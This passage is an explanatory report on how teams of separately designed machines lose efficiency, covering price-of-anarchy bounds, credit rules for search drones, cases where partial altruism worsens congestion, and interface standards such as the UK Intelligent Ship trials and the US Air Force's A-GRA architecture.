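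The formula doesn't cover a team with no links, but the conditions imply that the guarantee is then $1/n$. A machine that sees no other machine has to value each action at exactly what it would be worth alone, as the original search drones do. The team therefore always gets at least the largest of the machines' best solo results, and the best team result can't exceed the sum of those $n$ results.

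| What four machines can see | Efficiency guarantee |
|---|---|
| Everyone sees everyone | 1/2 |
| Three machines each lose sight of one teammate | 1/5 |
| The same, with consistent objectives | at least 1/3 |
| Nobody sees anybody | 1/4 |

Oddly, the guarantee is better when no machine can see any other than when three links are lost. If machines can see some of the others, their objectives may respond badly to what they see, whereas if they see none, only one objective satisfies the conditions. This is no reason to cut the links. Better objectives can't fully make up for missing links, however. If $m$ machines in a team have no links among themselves, no choice of objectives can guarantee more than $1/m$, because a machine that can't see the others can't tell an area they have all picked from one that only it can reach.

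Missing information does far less harm in some other problems. *Prices of Anarchy, Information, and Cooperation in Differential Games* (Başar and Zhu, 2011) studies controllers that continuously adjust one shared quantity, much as the tugs push one barge. It compares controllers that react to the current state with controllers that commit to a schedule in advance. In a simple class of these problems with many controllers, the total costs in the two cases differ by a factor of at most $\sqrt{2}$, about 1.41. The comparison assumes an equilibrium in both cases, which the two tugs never reached.

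### The smoothness argument

Equilibrium is a strong assumption for machines that have only just started working together. Roughgarden lists several ways it can fail: a game may have no equilibrium in fixed choices, finding one may take too much computation, or the players may not settle on the same one. Roughgarden uses a *smoothness argument* to show that many of the bounds still hold without equilibrium.

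Take a problem of cost in which the team's cost $C$ is the sum of the machines' costs $C_i$. The game is $(\lambda,\mu)$-smooth if, for any two sets of choices $s$ and $s^*$,

$$\sum_i C_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}) \le \lambda\, C(s^*) + \mu\, C(s).$$

On the left, each machine in turn switches alone from $s$ to its part in $s^*$, and the sum adds up what the switching machines would pay. Small values of $\lambda$ and $\mu$ mean that no machine can be hurt very much by what the others do. If $s$ is an equilibrium and $s^*$ the best outcome, no machine gains from its switch, so $C(s)$ is at most the left-hand side. Rearranging gives

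$$C(s) \le \frac{\lambda}{1-\mu}\, C(s^*).$$

Linear congestion games are smooth with $\lambda = 5/3$ and $\mu = 1/3$, which gives the 5/2 bound above. When the objective is to maximize value, the inequality reverses, and equilibria of valid utility games achieve at least half the optimal value.

The proof uses the equilibrium only once, to show that no machine would gain by switching to its part in the best outcome, and a weaker property is enough. A machine's *regret* is how much better it would have done by repeating the best single action, chosen with hindsight, in every round. Standard learning algorithms drive average regret towards zero. If every machine's average regret goes to zero, the team's average result satisfies the same bound, even if the machines never settle on fixed choices.

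Blum, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2008), in *Regret Minimization and the Price of Total Anarchy*, had already proved this for several classes of games, including valid utility games and linear congestion. They also found that learners do worse than players at equilibrium when jobs choose among $n$ identical links and the integrator cares only about the most heavily loaded link. The price of anarchy at equilibrium grows very slowly, as $\log n/\log\log n$, but for learners it grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{n}$. Each job responds to its own average delay, which can stay low even if some link is overloaded in every round. Many missions finish only when the slowest machine does, so a bound on total cost may not apply to them.

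Small departures from best replies do less damage. If no machine could cut its cost by more than a factor of 1.1 by switching, Roughgarden's formula raises the limit for linear congestion from 2.5 to about 2.9. If each machine in a valid utility game gets at least 90 per cent of what its best switch would bring, the guarantee falls from 50 to about 47 per cent.

### Subsystems designed apart

So far, one set of conditions has covered the whole team. In *Game Couplings*, a 2011 control conference paper, Balcan, Constantin and colleagues start from a situation closer to the integrator's, in which subsystems have local and possibly conflicting goals and their designers know little or nothing about how the other subsystems work.

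A *game coupling* is a game whose players are divided into fixed groups, which we can think of as one fleet per supplier. Each group has some good property whatever fixed behaviour the other groups adopt. The property might be that the group has an equilibrium, or that its own game is smooth.

Balcan and colleagues then define a group's *local price of anarchy* as its cost divided by the lowest cost it could have achieved given what the other groups did. If the group's own game is $(\lambda,\mu)$-smooth in this sense, its local price of anarchy is at most $\lambda/(1-\mu)$, even if the other groups are trying to harm it. A supplier could in principle offer that guarantee without knowing who else will be on the site.

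A low local price of anarchy guarantees much less than the integrator needs, because it takes the other groups' behaviour as given, including any harm that behaviour does. If each of the two prisoners counts as a group of one, each makes the best possible reply to the other and so has a local price of anarchy of 1, a perfect score, but together they still serve twice the lowest total sentence.

A bound for the whole team needs a further condition. Treat each group as a single player whose cost is the total for its members, and suppose that the game between these large players is $(\lambda',\mu')$-smooth. If $\mu'$ is smaller than $(1-\mu_j)/\lambda_j$ for every group $j$, the team's cost is at most

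$$\frac{\lambda'}{\min_j \frac{1-\mu_j}{\lambda_j} - \mu'}$$

times the lowest possible cost. With linear congestion, each fleet's local factor is 2.5. The values $\lambda' = 8/3$ and $\mu' = 0.15$ satisfy the condition and give about 10.7 for all the fleets together. The theorem also assumes that each group has a centre that recommends actions to its members, that its recommendations have vanishing regret for the group as a whole, and that each member does at least about as well as the advice it gets. Nobody could establish $\lambda'$ and $\mu'$ from one supplier's test results, because they describe how the fleets affect one another.

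Coupling can also destroy stability. Any two-player game couples two one-player games, each of which has a stable choice once the other player's behaviour is fixed. In Tsebelis's game between a driver and a police officer, no fixed pair of choices is stable.

Differences between groups can reduce the loss, though. Balcan and colleagues studied a game where players occupy points in a network and the team scores one for every link between occupied points. "Followers" count only their links to other players, while "leaders" also give weight to links to empty points. On some networks, if all $n$ players weigh links the same way, the best arrangement is worth at least $n$ times the worst equilibrium. Earlier work had found that a balanced mix of leaders and followers keeps that ratio below a constant, and Balcan and colleagues proved that such mixed teams have equilibria and can reach them. So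 a fleet from one maker may not always do better than a mixed one.

### Machines with fixed rules

Many standalone machines follow the rule they shipped with. They neither learn nor look for an equilibrium, so the bounds only partly cover them.

Blum and colleagues study the closest case, in which a team of learners in a valid utility game is joined by any number of players about whom nothing is assumed. The average result is still worth at least half of what the learners could have achieved by themselves. For example, if three learning drones could collect 30 alone and five drones could collect 50, a team of five in which two follow unknown fixed rules is guaranteed an average of at least 15, or 30 per cent of what all five could collect. The guarantee requires the combined team to meet the three conditions on objectives. Blum and colleagues warn that in some other games, unpredictable players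 can make the result arbitrarily bad.

A rule that reacts sensibly to teammates may not be enough either. Under *best-response play*, a machine always picks the action that would have been best against its teammates' current choices. Goemans, Mirrokni and Vetta (2005), in *Sink Equilibria and Convergence*, describe a valid utility game in which this play settles into results far below the optimum, although the price of anarchy is small. According to Blum and colleagues, the shortfall in such games can reach a factor of about $n$. The players in the example keep responding to each other's last moves and average almost no payoff, though each could have secured a payoff of one every round with an action that was always available.

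Another natural rule is *fictitious play*, in which a machine chooses its best response to how often its teammates have taken each action in the past. *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions* (2016) lists it among the rules that may not have vanishing regret outside special cases, such as two-player games where one player has only two options, so the smoothness bounds don't automatically cover it.

The loss can grow without limit when the machines follow fixed rules. For example, the two overcorrecting tugs drive the barge further off its line for as long as they keep pushing.

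An integrator can still get something from the theory by measuring regret in a trial. Roughgarden's bound doesn't depend on which algorithm a machine runs, only on how much regret the joint play produces. In a valid utility game, the average team value over a trial is at least

$$\frac{\text{best possible value} - \text{sum of the machines' average regrets}}{2}.$$

If the best possible value is 100 and the regrets add up to 10, the team must have averaged at least 45. To calculate the regrets, an evaluator needs each machine's objective and a way to work out what its other actions would have scored against the teammates' recorded choices. Suppliers may not want to disclose the objectives. The calculation also assumes that the same problem starts over every round, which suits repeated search flights better than pushing a barge that starts each round where the last push left it.

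## Does giving the machines the team's objective remove the loss?

So far the machines' objectives have been fixed. If the integrator could rewrite them, the obvious repair would be to give every machine the team's objective. This sometimes recovers the whole loss, but it can also leave the team with only half the value it could achieve. Changing the objectives of only some machines can even make the team perform worse than if none were changed.

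In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, a report from NASA's Ames Research Center, Wolpert and Tumer (1999) pose the general problem of what each agent in a large system should try to maximise so that the whole system scores well by a measure imposed from outside. They point out that a designer can write the agents' goals from scratch, whereas a regulator trying to prevent monopolies has to work around what people already want. An integrator who commissions every machine has the same freedom as the designer.

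### Credit rules

Game theorists call this choice of objectives *utility design*. In a covering task, such as the drones' search, the team gets an area's value only once, however many machines cover it. Utility design then means choosing a *credit rule*, which sets how much of an area's value each machine counts toward its own objective when several cover it.

*Equal sharing* divides an area's value among the drones over it. As we saw, this sends one of the two search drones to B, and the team gets the full value of 16. Rewarding each drone for its marginal contribution has the same effect, because a second drone over A adds nothing.

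A machine's marginal contribution is the team objective minus what its teammates would achieve without it. The machine's own choice can't affect the amount subtracted, so it makes the same choices under either objective. Under both, the team's best outcome is always an equilibrium, because no machine can improve on it by changing only its own choice.

The two credit rules lead to different choices if B is worth only 4. Under equal sharing, each drone still gets 5 at A, so both stay and the team collects 10 out of a possible 14. Under marginal contribution, one of them goes to B.

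Marginal contribution also copes better with imperfect sensors than equal sharing does. If each drone has a 60 per cent chance of spotting what is in its area, and B is worth 6 again, splitting up yields 9.6 on average and searching A together yields 8.4. Equal sharing credits each drone with 4.2 when both search A, but a drone that moves to B gets only 3.6, so they stay together. Under marginal contribution, the second drone gets only 2.4 at A, so it moves to B. If the chance is 30 per cent, searching A together is the better plan, and both drones stay there under marginal contribution.

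### Where marginal contribution fails

Suppose areas A and B are worth 1 each and area C is worth nothing. Machine 1 can choose A or B, and machine 2 can choose A or C. If machine 1 is at A and machine 2 is at C, neither can raise the team's total by moving alone. The team can therefore get stuck at 1 when 2 is possible, as with the long-range and short-range drones earlier.

The trap doesn't depend on ties. If B is worth 0.9 and C is worth 0.1, either machine would lower the team's value by moving alone, so the team stays at 1.1 out of a possible 1.9. Both machines calculate the team's value correctly, but reaching 1.9 requires both to move.

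Equal sharing moves the team out of this arrangement. Machine 2 earns a credit of one half by moving to A, although the move adds nothing for the team. That cuts machine 1's credit at A to one half, so machine 1 leaves for B. Giving the machines an objective that differs from the team's can therefore lead to a better result for the team.

### The 0.632 guarantee

Too little credit for a shared area leaves machines stranded, as happened to machine 2, and too much keeps them crowded together. Paccagnan and colleagues turn the search for the best credit rule into a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. For two machines and a covering task, we can find the best rule by hand. Let $x$ be the credit each machine gets when both cover an area worth 1.

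Too much credit can reduce what the team collects when both machines are at an area worth 1 and one of them could reach another area worth $x$. That machine wouldn't raise its credit by leaving, so the team may collect only 1 of the available $1+x$.

Too little credit causes a loss when each machine covers an area worth 1/2 but could instead cover the other machine's area together with a spare one worth $(1-x)/2$. A machine that switched alone would earn $x/2$ for the shared area and $(1-x)/2$ for the spare one, a total of 1/2, so it gains nothing by switching. The team's total stays at 1, although it would be $2-x$ if both machines switched.

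These are the worst cases, so the efficiency guarantee is the smaller of $1/(1+x)$ and $1/(2-x)$. It is highest at $x = 1/2$, where both equal 2/3, so equal sharing is the best possible rule for two machines. Marginal contribution ($x=0$) and the drones' original objective ($x=1$) each guarantee only 1/2.

In larger teams the best rule gives slightly less than equal shares. When $j$ machines cover an area worth $v$, each counts

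$$f^*(j) = v\,\frac{(j-1)!}{e-1}\left(e - \sum_{i=0}^{j-1}\frac{1}{i!}\right),$$

where $e$ is about 2.718. A machine alone gets full credit, each of two machines gets 0.42 of the value, and each of three gets 0.25. This rule guarantees $1 - 1/e$, or about 0.632, for any number of machines. Equal sharing guarantees $n/(2n-1)$ for $n$ machines, which starts at 2/3 and falls towards 1/2. Paccagnan and colleagues also show that the smoothness argument can't prove more than 1/2 for any credit rule here, so an integrator who relied on it would never find the better one.

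A rule with a higher guarantee can still do worse on a particular job. The table shows the worst equilibrium under each rule in the problems above, assuming perfect sensors.

| Credit for a shared area | Areas worth 10 and 6 | Areas worth 10 and 4 | Areas A, B and C | Guarantee for any number of machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full value to each | 10 of 16 | 10 of 14 | 1 of 2 | none above zero |
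| Equal shares | 16 of 16 | 10 of 14 | 2 of 2 | 0.5 |
| Marginal contribution | 16 of 16 | 14 of 14 | 1 of 2 | 0.5 |
| The rule $f^*$ | 16 of 16 | 10 of 14 | 2 of 2 | 0.632 |

When the areas are worth 10 and 4, $f^*$ credits each drone at A with 4.18, just enough to keep both there. An integrator who knows the areas in advance may do better with marginal contribution. A supplier that can't foresee its drones' missions has more reason to choose $f^*$.

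### A machine that cannot see its teammates

Every rule except the first requires a machine to know how many others have chosen the same area. Singh, Wesley and Brown (2025), in *Optimal Utility Design with Arbitrary Information Networks*, extend the linear program to teams in which machines may not see all the others' choices. They call a machine *blind* if it sees only its own choice, and the other machines see everyone's.

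They calculated the best guarantee for covering tasks with 15 machines. One blind machine lowers it from about 0.63 to 1/2, and $k$ blind machines lower it to $1/(1+k)$, though never below $1/15$. Marginal contribution already achieves these lower guarantees, so the more refined rule offers no improvement once one machine is blind.

The problem with areas A, B and C shows why. If machine 1 is blind, it rates A and B equally and may choose A. The team then gets 1 out of 2 wherever machine 2 goes. No credit rule can prevent this, because machine 1 can't react to a teammate it can't detect. Many standalone machines are probably blind, since their makers had no reason to add an input for teammates' choices.

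Singh and colleagues also studied unexpected communication failures. They used 15 machines and a task in which an area's value grows with the square root of the number of machines there. The credit rule designed for full communication gave a guarantee close to the best possible one, even after some or all of the machines went blind. They suggest using that rule when a designer can't predict which links will fail. This is encouraging, but the calculations cover only one kind of task and one team size. The best possible guarantee for the damaged network may also be much lower than the guarantee before the failure.

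### Changing only some of the machines

A buyer can often change one supplier's machines but not another's. In a search, changing only some of the machines may be enough. If one of the two original drones switches to marginal contribution and can see the other over A, it flies to B, and the team collects everything. If ten original drones all hover over one of ten equally valuable areas, redesigning four of them raises the number of areas searched from one to five.

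Congestion is less forgiving. When a share $x$ of a fleet uses a route that takes $\ell(x)$ hours, the *marginal cost* of the route is

$$\ell^{mc}(x) = \ell(x) + x\,\ell'(x).$$

The first term is a vehicle's own travel time, and the second is the delay it causes everyone else on the route. In this literature, a *selfish* vehicle takes the route with the lowest travel time and an *altruistic* one takes the route with the lowest marginal cost. On any network, if a large fleet of small vehicles is entirely altruistic, its equilibrium is the best possible outcome.

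The tunnel in the earlier example takes $x$ hours, so each vehicle that enters it adds $2x$ hours to the fleet's total travel time, while each vehicle on the ring road always adds 1. Altruistic vehicles therefore stop entering the tunnel once half the fleet is in it, which is the best split. Making only some of the vehicles altruistic also helps. If a quarter are altruistic, they all take the ring road, and the average trip falls from 60 minutes to about 49. If half are altruistic, it falls to 45, the lowest possible.

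In the half-and-half fleet, however, the redesigned vehicles take an hour while the selfish ones take 30 minutes. An evaluator who scored each vehicle by its own trip time would rank the redesigned vehicles last, even though they are the useful ones.

### How partial altruism can backfire

Brown (2020), in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, studies how much harm a partial redesign can do when no single vehicle is big enough to affect the traffic (the meaning of "nonatomic"). The *perversity index* measures this harm as the worst-case ratio of congestion at equilibrium when some of the traffic is altruistic to congestion at equilibrium when all of it is selfish.

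In one of Brown's worst cases, put in terms of vehicles, half of a fleet is heavy and half is light, and three routes cross the site. A long road always takes 120 minutes. A bridge takes $120x$ minutes, where $x$ is the share of the fleet on it. A causeway always takes 60 minutes but can't bear the heavy vehicles.

When every vehicle is selfish, the heavy ones use the bridge, the light ones use the causeway, and every trip takes an hour. No other assignment of routes would lower the average trip time. If the integrator makes the heavy vehicles altruistic, they can settle on the long road while the light ones use the bridge. This can happen because the bridge's marginal cost is $240x$, which is 120 minutes when half the fleet uses it, the same as the long road's.

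| Fleet | Heavy vehicles | Light vehicles | Average trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| All selfish | Bridge, 60 min | Causeway, 60 min | 60 min |
| Heavy vehicles altruistic | Long road, 120 min | Bridge, 60 min | 90 min |

No vehicle would do better by its own objective if it switched, so this is an equilibrium. The ratio is 1.5. Each heavy vehicle gives up an hour to clear the bridge for light vehicles that save nothing by using it.

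This example relies on ties, and the original arrangement is also still an equilibrium. With slightly different times, 119 minutes for the long road and 61 for the causeway, the bad outcome is the only equilibrium. The average trip then takes 89.5 minutes, compared with 61 when all the vehicles were selfish. In either version, making the light vehicles altruistic as well would restore the best outcome.

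Steeper congestion does more damage. Suppose the bridge takes $60(2x)^p$ minutes. With half the fleet on it, the trip still takes 60 minutes, but the marginal cost is $p+1$ times that. A long road of $60(p+1)$ minutes is now enough to draw the heavy vehicles away, and the average trip rises to

$$\tfrac12\cdot 60(p+1) + \tfrac12\cdot 60 = 60\left(1+\tfrac{p}{2}\right).$$

Brown proves that $1+p/2$ is the worst possible ratio for travel times of degree $p$ on any *series-parallel* network, meaning one built by joining routes end to end or side by side. On such networks, the others' altruism never makes the selfish vehicles worse off as a group, so the altruistic vehicles bear all the harm.

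| Degree $p$ | Perversity index, half the traffic altruistic | Price of anarchy, all selfish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.63 |
| 4 | 3 | 2.15 |
| 10 | 6 | 3.51 |

The two columns have different baselines, since the perversity index compares a mixed fleet with a selfish one rather than with the best outcome. But a selfish fleet can't beat the best outcome, so a mixed fleet that is 1.5 times as bad as a selfish one is also at least 1.5 times as bad as the best outcome. That is above the 4/3 limit for selfish fleets.

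If a share $a$ of the traffic is altruistic, the limit is $1+pa$ when $a$ is at most one half and $1+p(1-a)$ when it is larger. A pilot that redesigns a tenth of the vehicles can therefore lengthen the average trip by at most 10 per cent when travel times are linear, but could double it when they are of degree 10.

### Small teams can get stuck

Making every machine in a finite team altruistic doesn't guarantee the best result. Chen and colleagues find that with linear congestion, the worst-case price of anarchy in such teams rises from 5/2 when every machine is selfish to 3 when every machine minimises the team's total cost.

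Their example works with the three warehouse robots from earlier if each corridor now takes two minutes for every robot in it. Each dock still takes one minute for every robot using it. The robots take 3 minutes each (9 in total) if all three follow their direct plans, and 9 minutes each (27 in total) if all three take their roundabout plans.

Suppose the robots are all on roundabout plans and one could switch. Its own time would fall from 9 minutes to 8, so a selfish robot would switch. But the others' combined time would rise by one minute, so the total would stay at 27 and an altruistic robot would have no reason to switch. As with areas A, B and C, the team needs several changes at once to improve.

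Shared equipment can trap altruistic machines even more firmly. Suppose ten robots split the running cost of an old generator when they could all use a new one that costs 1. A selfish robot switches once its share of the old generator's cost exceeds 1, so the team never pays more than ten times what it needs to. An altruistic robot never switches alone, because the old generator would keep running for the other nine and the team would pay for both. There is therefore no limit to how much a team of altruistic robots can overpay.

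Chen and colleagues also found that the *best* equilibrium improves with altruism. In linear congestion, their upper limit on its cost falls from twice the optimum to the optimum itself. Altruistic objectives therefore suit a team that starts in a good arrangement, for instance with routes assigned before departure, because the machines then have no reason to leave it. Without such a start, the team may get stuck in a much worse arrangement.

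### Where partial altruism helps

In the heavy-vehicle example, the trouble came from a causeway that only some of the fleet could use. If a network consists only of parallel routes that are open to every vehicle, adding altruistic traffic never makes a large fleet of small vehicles worse off. Hill and Brown (2024), in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, extend this to all series-parallel networks that meet two conditions:

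1. Every vehicle can use every permitted route.
2. Every route that the network makes physically possible is permitted.

Under these conditions, every increase in the altruistic share lowers the average travel time or leaves it unchanged.

The second condition is easy to overlook. In one of Hill and Brown's examples, all the vehicles have the same access, yet altruism still does harm. We can picture it as a yard with two entrances and two exits. The narrow entrance and the narrow exit each take $2x$ hours, where $x$ is the share of the fleet using that entrance or exit. The wide ones always take an hour each. A bypass takes three hours, and a site rule forbids using both the wide entrance and the wide exit.

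A selfish fleet splits evenly between the two routes that combine a narrow gate with a wide one, and every trip takes two hours. If half the fleet becomes altruistic, the selfish half can go through both narrow gates, still in two hours, while the altruistic half takes the bypass. The average then rises to two and a half hours. If the integrator lifts the rule, the altruistic vehicles can use both wide gates, and the average returns to two hours.

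Small teams can benefit as well if their choices are simple. Suppose each machine picks one resource, such as a charging dock, from a list open to all, and delays are linear. Chen and colleagues show that if a share $a$ of the machines is fully altruistic and the rest are selfish, the price of anarchy is at most

$$\frac{4-2a}{3-a}.$$

The worst-case ratio of total delay to the minimum possible falls from 4/3 with no altruistic machines to 1.2 when half are altruistic and 1 when all are. This result assumes that the machines don't choose at random. If ten robots each pick one of ten identical docks at random, their expected total delay is 19, compared with 10 if each robot had its own dock. Altruism doesn't help in this case, because every dock looks equally good.

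The result for parallel routes also does not extend to a few large fleets that each split their traffic between routes. *From Altruism to Non-Cooperation in Routing Games* (Azad, Altman and El-Azouzi, 2008) gives numerical examples in which partial cooperation between two such users creates several equilibria on parallel routes, where selfish users would have only one. An integrator with two suppliers, each running its own central dispatcher, is closer to this case than to Hill and Brown's.

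Outside traffic, the effect of altruism depends on whether cooperation brings diminishing or increasing returns. In *Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games*, Hill, Brown and Paarporn (2024) study large populations whose members either cooperate or defect. They prove that altruistic members can do harm only if the population's average payoff is a convex function of the share who cooperate, meaning each extra cooperator adds more (or subtracts less) than the one before.

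One of their examples is a prisoner's dilemma played for points. Two cooperators get 21 each and two defectors get 20 each. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator gets 1 and the defector 22. If a share $u$ cooperates, the average payoff is

$$W(u) = 18u^2 - 17u + 20.$$

A selfish population defects and averages 20. The average is lowest, near 16, when about 47 per cent cooperate, and Hill and colleagues show that a population with enough altruists can have an equilibrium there. That equilibrium looks fragile, because a few extra cooperators would lead the remaining altruists to cooperate too. But if 60 per cent of the population is altruistic and all the altruists cooperate, the average is still only 16.3. None of them would switch back, because one more defector would lower the average. The average exceeds 20 only when more than about 94 per cent cooperate.

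### What an integrator would have to check

Access is the easiest thing to check. Before changing one supplier's machines, an integrator can list the routes, docks or radio channels that each type can use, along with any combinations that site rules forbid. If the lists differ, a redesign is no longer guaranteed to be harmless, though it may still be. Sometimes opening the missing route is a better remedy than redesigning the machines.

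If the fleet is large and the network is series-parallel, the integrator can calculate a limit on the harm from how steeply delays rise near capacity and the share of machines due to change. With only a few machines, the integrator has to look for bad equilibria directly, including those the team can escape only if several machines change at once. In search tasks, it matters more whether each machine can see its teammates' choices and whether its objective responds to them.

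These conditions come from mathematical models, and a real site may meet them only roughly. A simulation of the planned mix can test the redesign more directly if it starts from several arrangements and compares the result with the unchanged team. In the bridge example, comparing the redesigned fleet with the best possible result would show only that it was 30 minutes slower than it could be. A run with the old software would be needed to show that the redesign had caused the delay.

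## Do common interfaces turn separately bought machines into a team?

A buyer who can't rewrite a supplier's decision rule can still require all the machines to follow a common *interface standard*, a rule for how machines exchange data and commands. This is a fairly small demand, since each supplier can keep its decision rule private as long as its machine sends and accepts messages in the agreed form.

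Even sharing data can be hard. *Navy Interoperability*, an article from the US research organisation CNA, describes tests in the 1980s of Aegis, a weapon system on American warships. Aegis was excellent at tracking aircraft but much less effective at sharing what it tracked. Newer trials show that integrators can connect software from many suppliers, and even swap one supplier's product for another's, but there is far less evidence that the connected machines make good choices together.

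### Britain's Intelligent Ship

*The UK's Intelligent Ship project*, by Tate, Purvis and colleagues, is one of the fullest public accounts of a trial with many suppliers. It describes a programme that used a simulated warship and was funded by Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory. The second phase ended in March 2022. Large and small companies, some from outside defence, were selected through a competition and developed ten decision-making applications. Each supplier's project included a test of its application alone with an operator. The IT company CGI then led the work of joining all ten to SYCOIEA, a government research tool that evaluates threats and coordinates responses to them.

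The applications worked in overlapping groups. One group planned the ship's route with the commanding officer, and another updated the route as events unfolded. A third predicted and assessed threats, and a fourth helped officers decide how to respond to fire, flooding and other damage. TacNav, a navigation application, belonged to every group, so a change of course could affect the work of all four.

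The applications communicated through the Intelligent Ship Artificial Intelligence Network, or ISAIN. When one application needs information or wants a task done, it works like this:

1. The application sends its request to ISAIN, without naming another application.
2. ISAIN looks up in its configuration which connected application should handle the request.
3. Where the formats differ, converters translate between each application's format and ISAIN's own data model.

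The requesting application never addresses the provider directly, so the integrator can replace the provider with another that does a similar job without changing the requesting application. The applications can also be written in different programming languages. Suppliers received a software kit for checking, before integration, that their product connected to ISAIN and exchanged data in the expected format.

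That check can't show whether the replacement suits the rest of the team. For example, a route planner that saves fuel and one that avoids detection can both return routes in the same format. If the integrator swaps one for the other, every message still arrives, but the engineers and the gunners have to work with a different kind of route.

### Direct links and human go-betweens

CGI's team ran four evaluation events in a Dstl simulator, with Royal Navy advisers as the operators. In the scenario, the operators planned their entry to the mission area, made a transit with a submarine threat and an intelligence-gathering task, and then handled air defence and damage control.

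The evaluators compared two arrangements. In the "non-networked" one, each application advised a person, and people passed information between applications. In the "networked" one, the applications exchanged information directly and advised the operators as a team. Operators then rated their workload, situational awareness and trust in the automation.

| What operators rated | Effect of direct links | Where it appeared |
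|---|---|---|
| Time pressure | Lower | Mostly air defence and damage control |
| Mental demand | Possibly lower | Mostly air defence and damage control |
| Situational awareness | Lower | Entry planning, transit and dealing with probes |
| Trust in the system | Lower | No particular task singled out |

Tate and colleagues describe these effects only as "potentially" significant and don't report their size. They offer three possible reasons for the drop in awareness. Operators who delegate planning may understand the plan less well. The particular tasks may have affected awareness. Or the operators may have been learning, because they did the networked runs before the non-networked ones.

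Given the order of the runs, the finding on time pressure looks more reliable than those on awareness and trust. Practice should have made operators more aware in the later, non-networked runs, which could explain the whole difference in awareness and might explain the difference in trust. Practice should also have made the later runs feel less rushed, but operators felt less rushed in the earlier ones.

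The software was also immature. Nobody had run this combination of applications before, and the project made no specific effort to tune it for awareness or trust. The evaluators did not compare it with the Navy's current systems, partly because serving operators are so used to those systems that they might judge the new applications only by how well they reproduced the old process.

The ratings don't measure whether the ship made better decisions. Tate and colleagues don't report how often it stopped an attack or controlled a fire in each arrangement, or how close those results came to the best these applications could have achieved, so nobody can calculate a price of anarchy from the trial.

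They do report one result about the ship's behaviour, from an application called Blue Mirror that tried to predict the ship's changes of course using only what an opponent might observe. It was 50 to 90 per cent accurate, depending on how precise the prediction had to be, and beat simple benchmarks such as assuming that the ship will do whatever it has done most often. In the block-carrying experiment, students paired with a fully autonomous agent found it harder to work with because they couldn't anticipate it. Predictability makes machines easier to work with, but on a warship it also helps the enemy.

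The project's firmest lesson for integrators was that the machines needed *arbitration*, a rule or component that decides between conflicting proposals. For example, TacNav might propose a sharp turn to avoid a missile while a damage-control application proposes a steady course to limit flooding. Even if ISAIN delivers both proposals perfectly, a person, rule or component still has to choose between them. During phase 2 the developers added a way for people to approve the applications' decisions at the network level. Human approval suits slow decisions better than a missile attack, and it gives operators back some of the work that direct links had taken off them.

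### The US Air Force's common architecture

The Intelligent Ship joined different applications on one vessel. The US Air Force has a related problem with its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, drones meant to fly alongside crewed fighters, because it wants to buy the aircraft from one company and the software that flies their missions from another.

To make this possible, it owns a *reference architecture*, a published template that fixes a system's parts and the interfaces between them. The Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA) splits a drone's software into two parts and standardises the connection between them. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees fighter purchases, describes the split in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA's AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight*. *Flight autonomy* is tied to the particular aircraft and keeps it flying safely, while *mission autonomy* decides how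 to carry out a person's instructions, much as a pilot would.

When a person orders a drone to take off, the mission software passes the order to the flight software, which controls the aircraft. A supplier can therefore change its mission software without touching the flight software that keeps the aircraft in the air. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures* lists benefits including rapid updates that don't affect airworthiness and an end to "vendor lock", in which a buyer depends on one company for every change.

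In *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem*, published on 12 February 2026, the U.S. Air Force said Collins, part of the defence group RTX, was working with General Atomics on its YFQ-42 aircraft, and Shield AI was working with Anduril on the YFQ-44. It said both pairs had started semi-autonomous flight tests.

Air Force Times' *US Air Force's CCA program advances with auto-flying software integration* (2026) reported that the General Atomics aircraft had followed commands from an operator on the ground for more than four hours under Collins's software. Anduril was still awaiting its first flight with Shield AI's software, Hivemind. Helfrich announced that flight on 25 February. The aircraft switched midflight from Hivemind to Anduril's own software, Lattice. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight* quotes Anduril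 as saying that Lattice then completed the same test points.

These results support the Air Force's claim that it can separate mission software from the aircraft, at least for basic flying. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, whose unit works out how to operate the drones, compared the early tests to a student pilot's first lessons in staying in their space, flying, and avoiding other aircraft. Jensen also said that A-GRA sets a baseline but that the competing programs are not the same or completely equal, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

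Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, from the government site that hosts the standard, promises that buyers can swap programs "in hours rather than months". Shield AI's Ben Bradley told a magazine that connecting the company's Hivemind program to a new aircraft takes weeks. Both could be right if swaps take hours only after the first connection is working.

The Air Force published A-GRA in July 2026, and Air Force Materiel Command dates the announcement to the 28th. A company outside the programme can now build to the template before it has a contract. A-GRA's companion, the Universal Command and Control Interface (UCI), is a set of common messages for running missions across vehicles, sensors and software. Open Arsenal's *Universal Command and Control (C2) Interface (UCI) Standard* (2026) contains version 2.5, released in January.

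### Has any formation mixed suppliers' software?

A midflight switch runs two suppliers' programs on the same aircraft one after the other, so neither has to respond to the other. Flying two aircraft in formation under different programs would be a harder test, because each program would have to respond to turns, delays and choices of target that another company's engineers had designed.

No such flight appears in public reports up to early December 2026. The first formation of Collaborative Combat Aircraft flew on 26 October. Stassis (2026), in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*, credits Shield AI's Hivemind software with enabling the aircraft to fly together and practise tactics against opponents beyond visual range. Shield AI did not specify how many aircraft or which models took part, according to UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous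 drones fly in formation for the first time*. Even if the aircraft came from two manufacturers, they relied on one company's software to work as a team.

Other demonstrations come closer in some respects. Defense Daily's *Shield AI, Destinus Demonstrating Collaborative Autonomy Between Drones For Use In Ukraine* describes cooperation between the Dutch company Destinus's Hornet drone and Shield AI's V-BAT, but the partners had installed Shield AI's Hivemind software on both. Swarm Aero (2026) says that one operator used its command software, Legion, to direct seven different platforms during a US Navy experiment in Florida, and that Legion works with many vendors' autonomy products. This is the company's own account, and it describes the operator coordinating the platforms.

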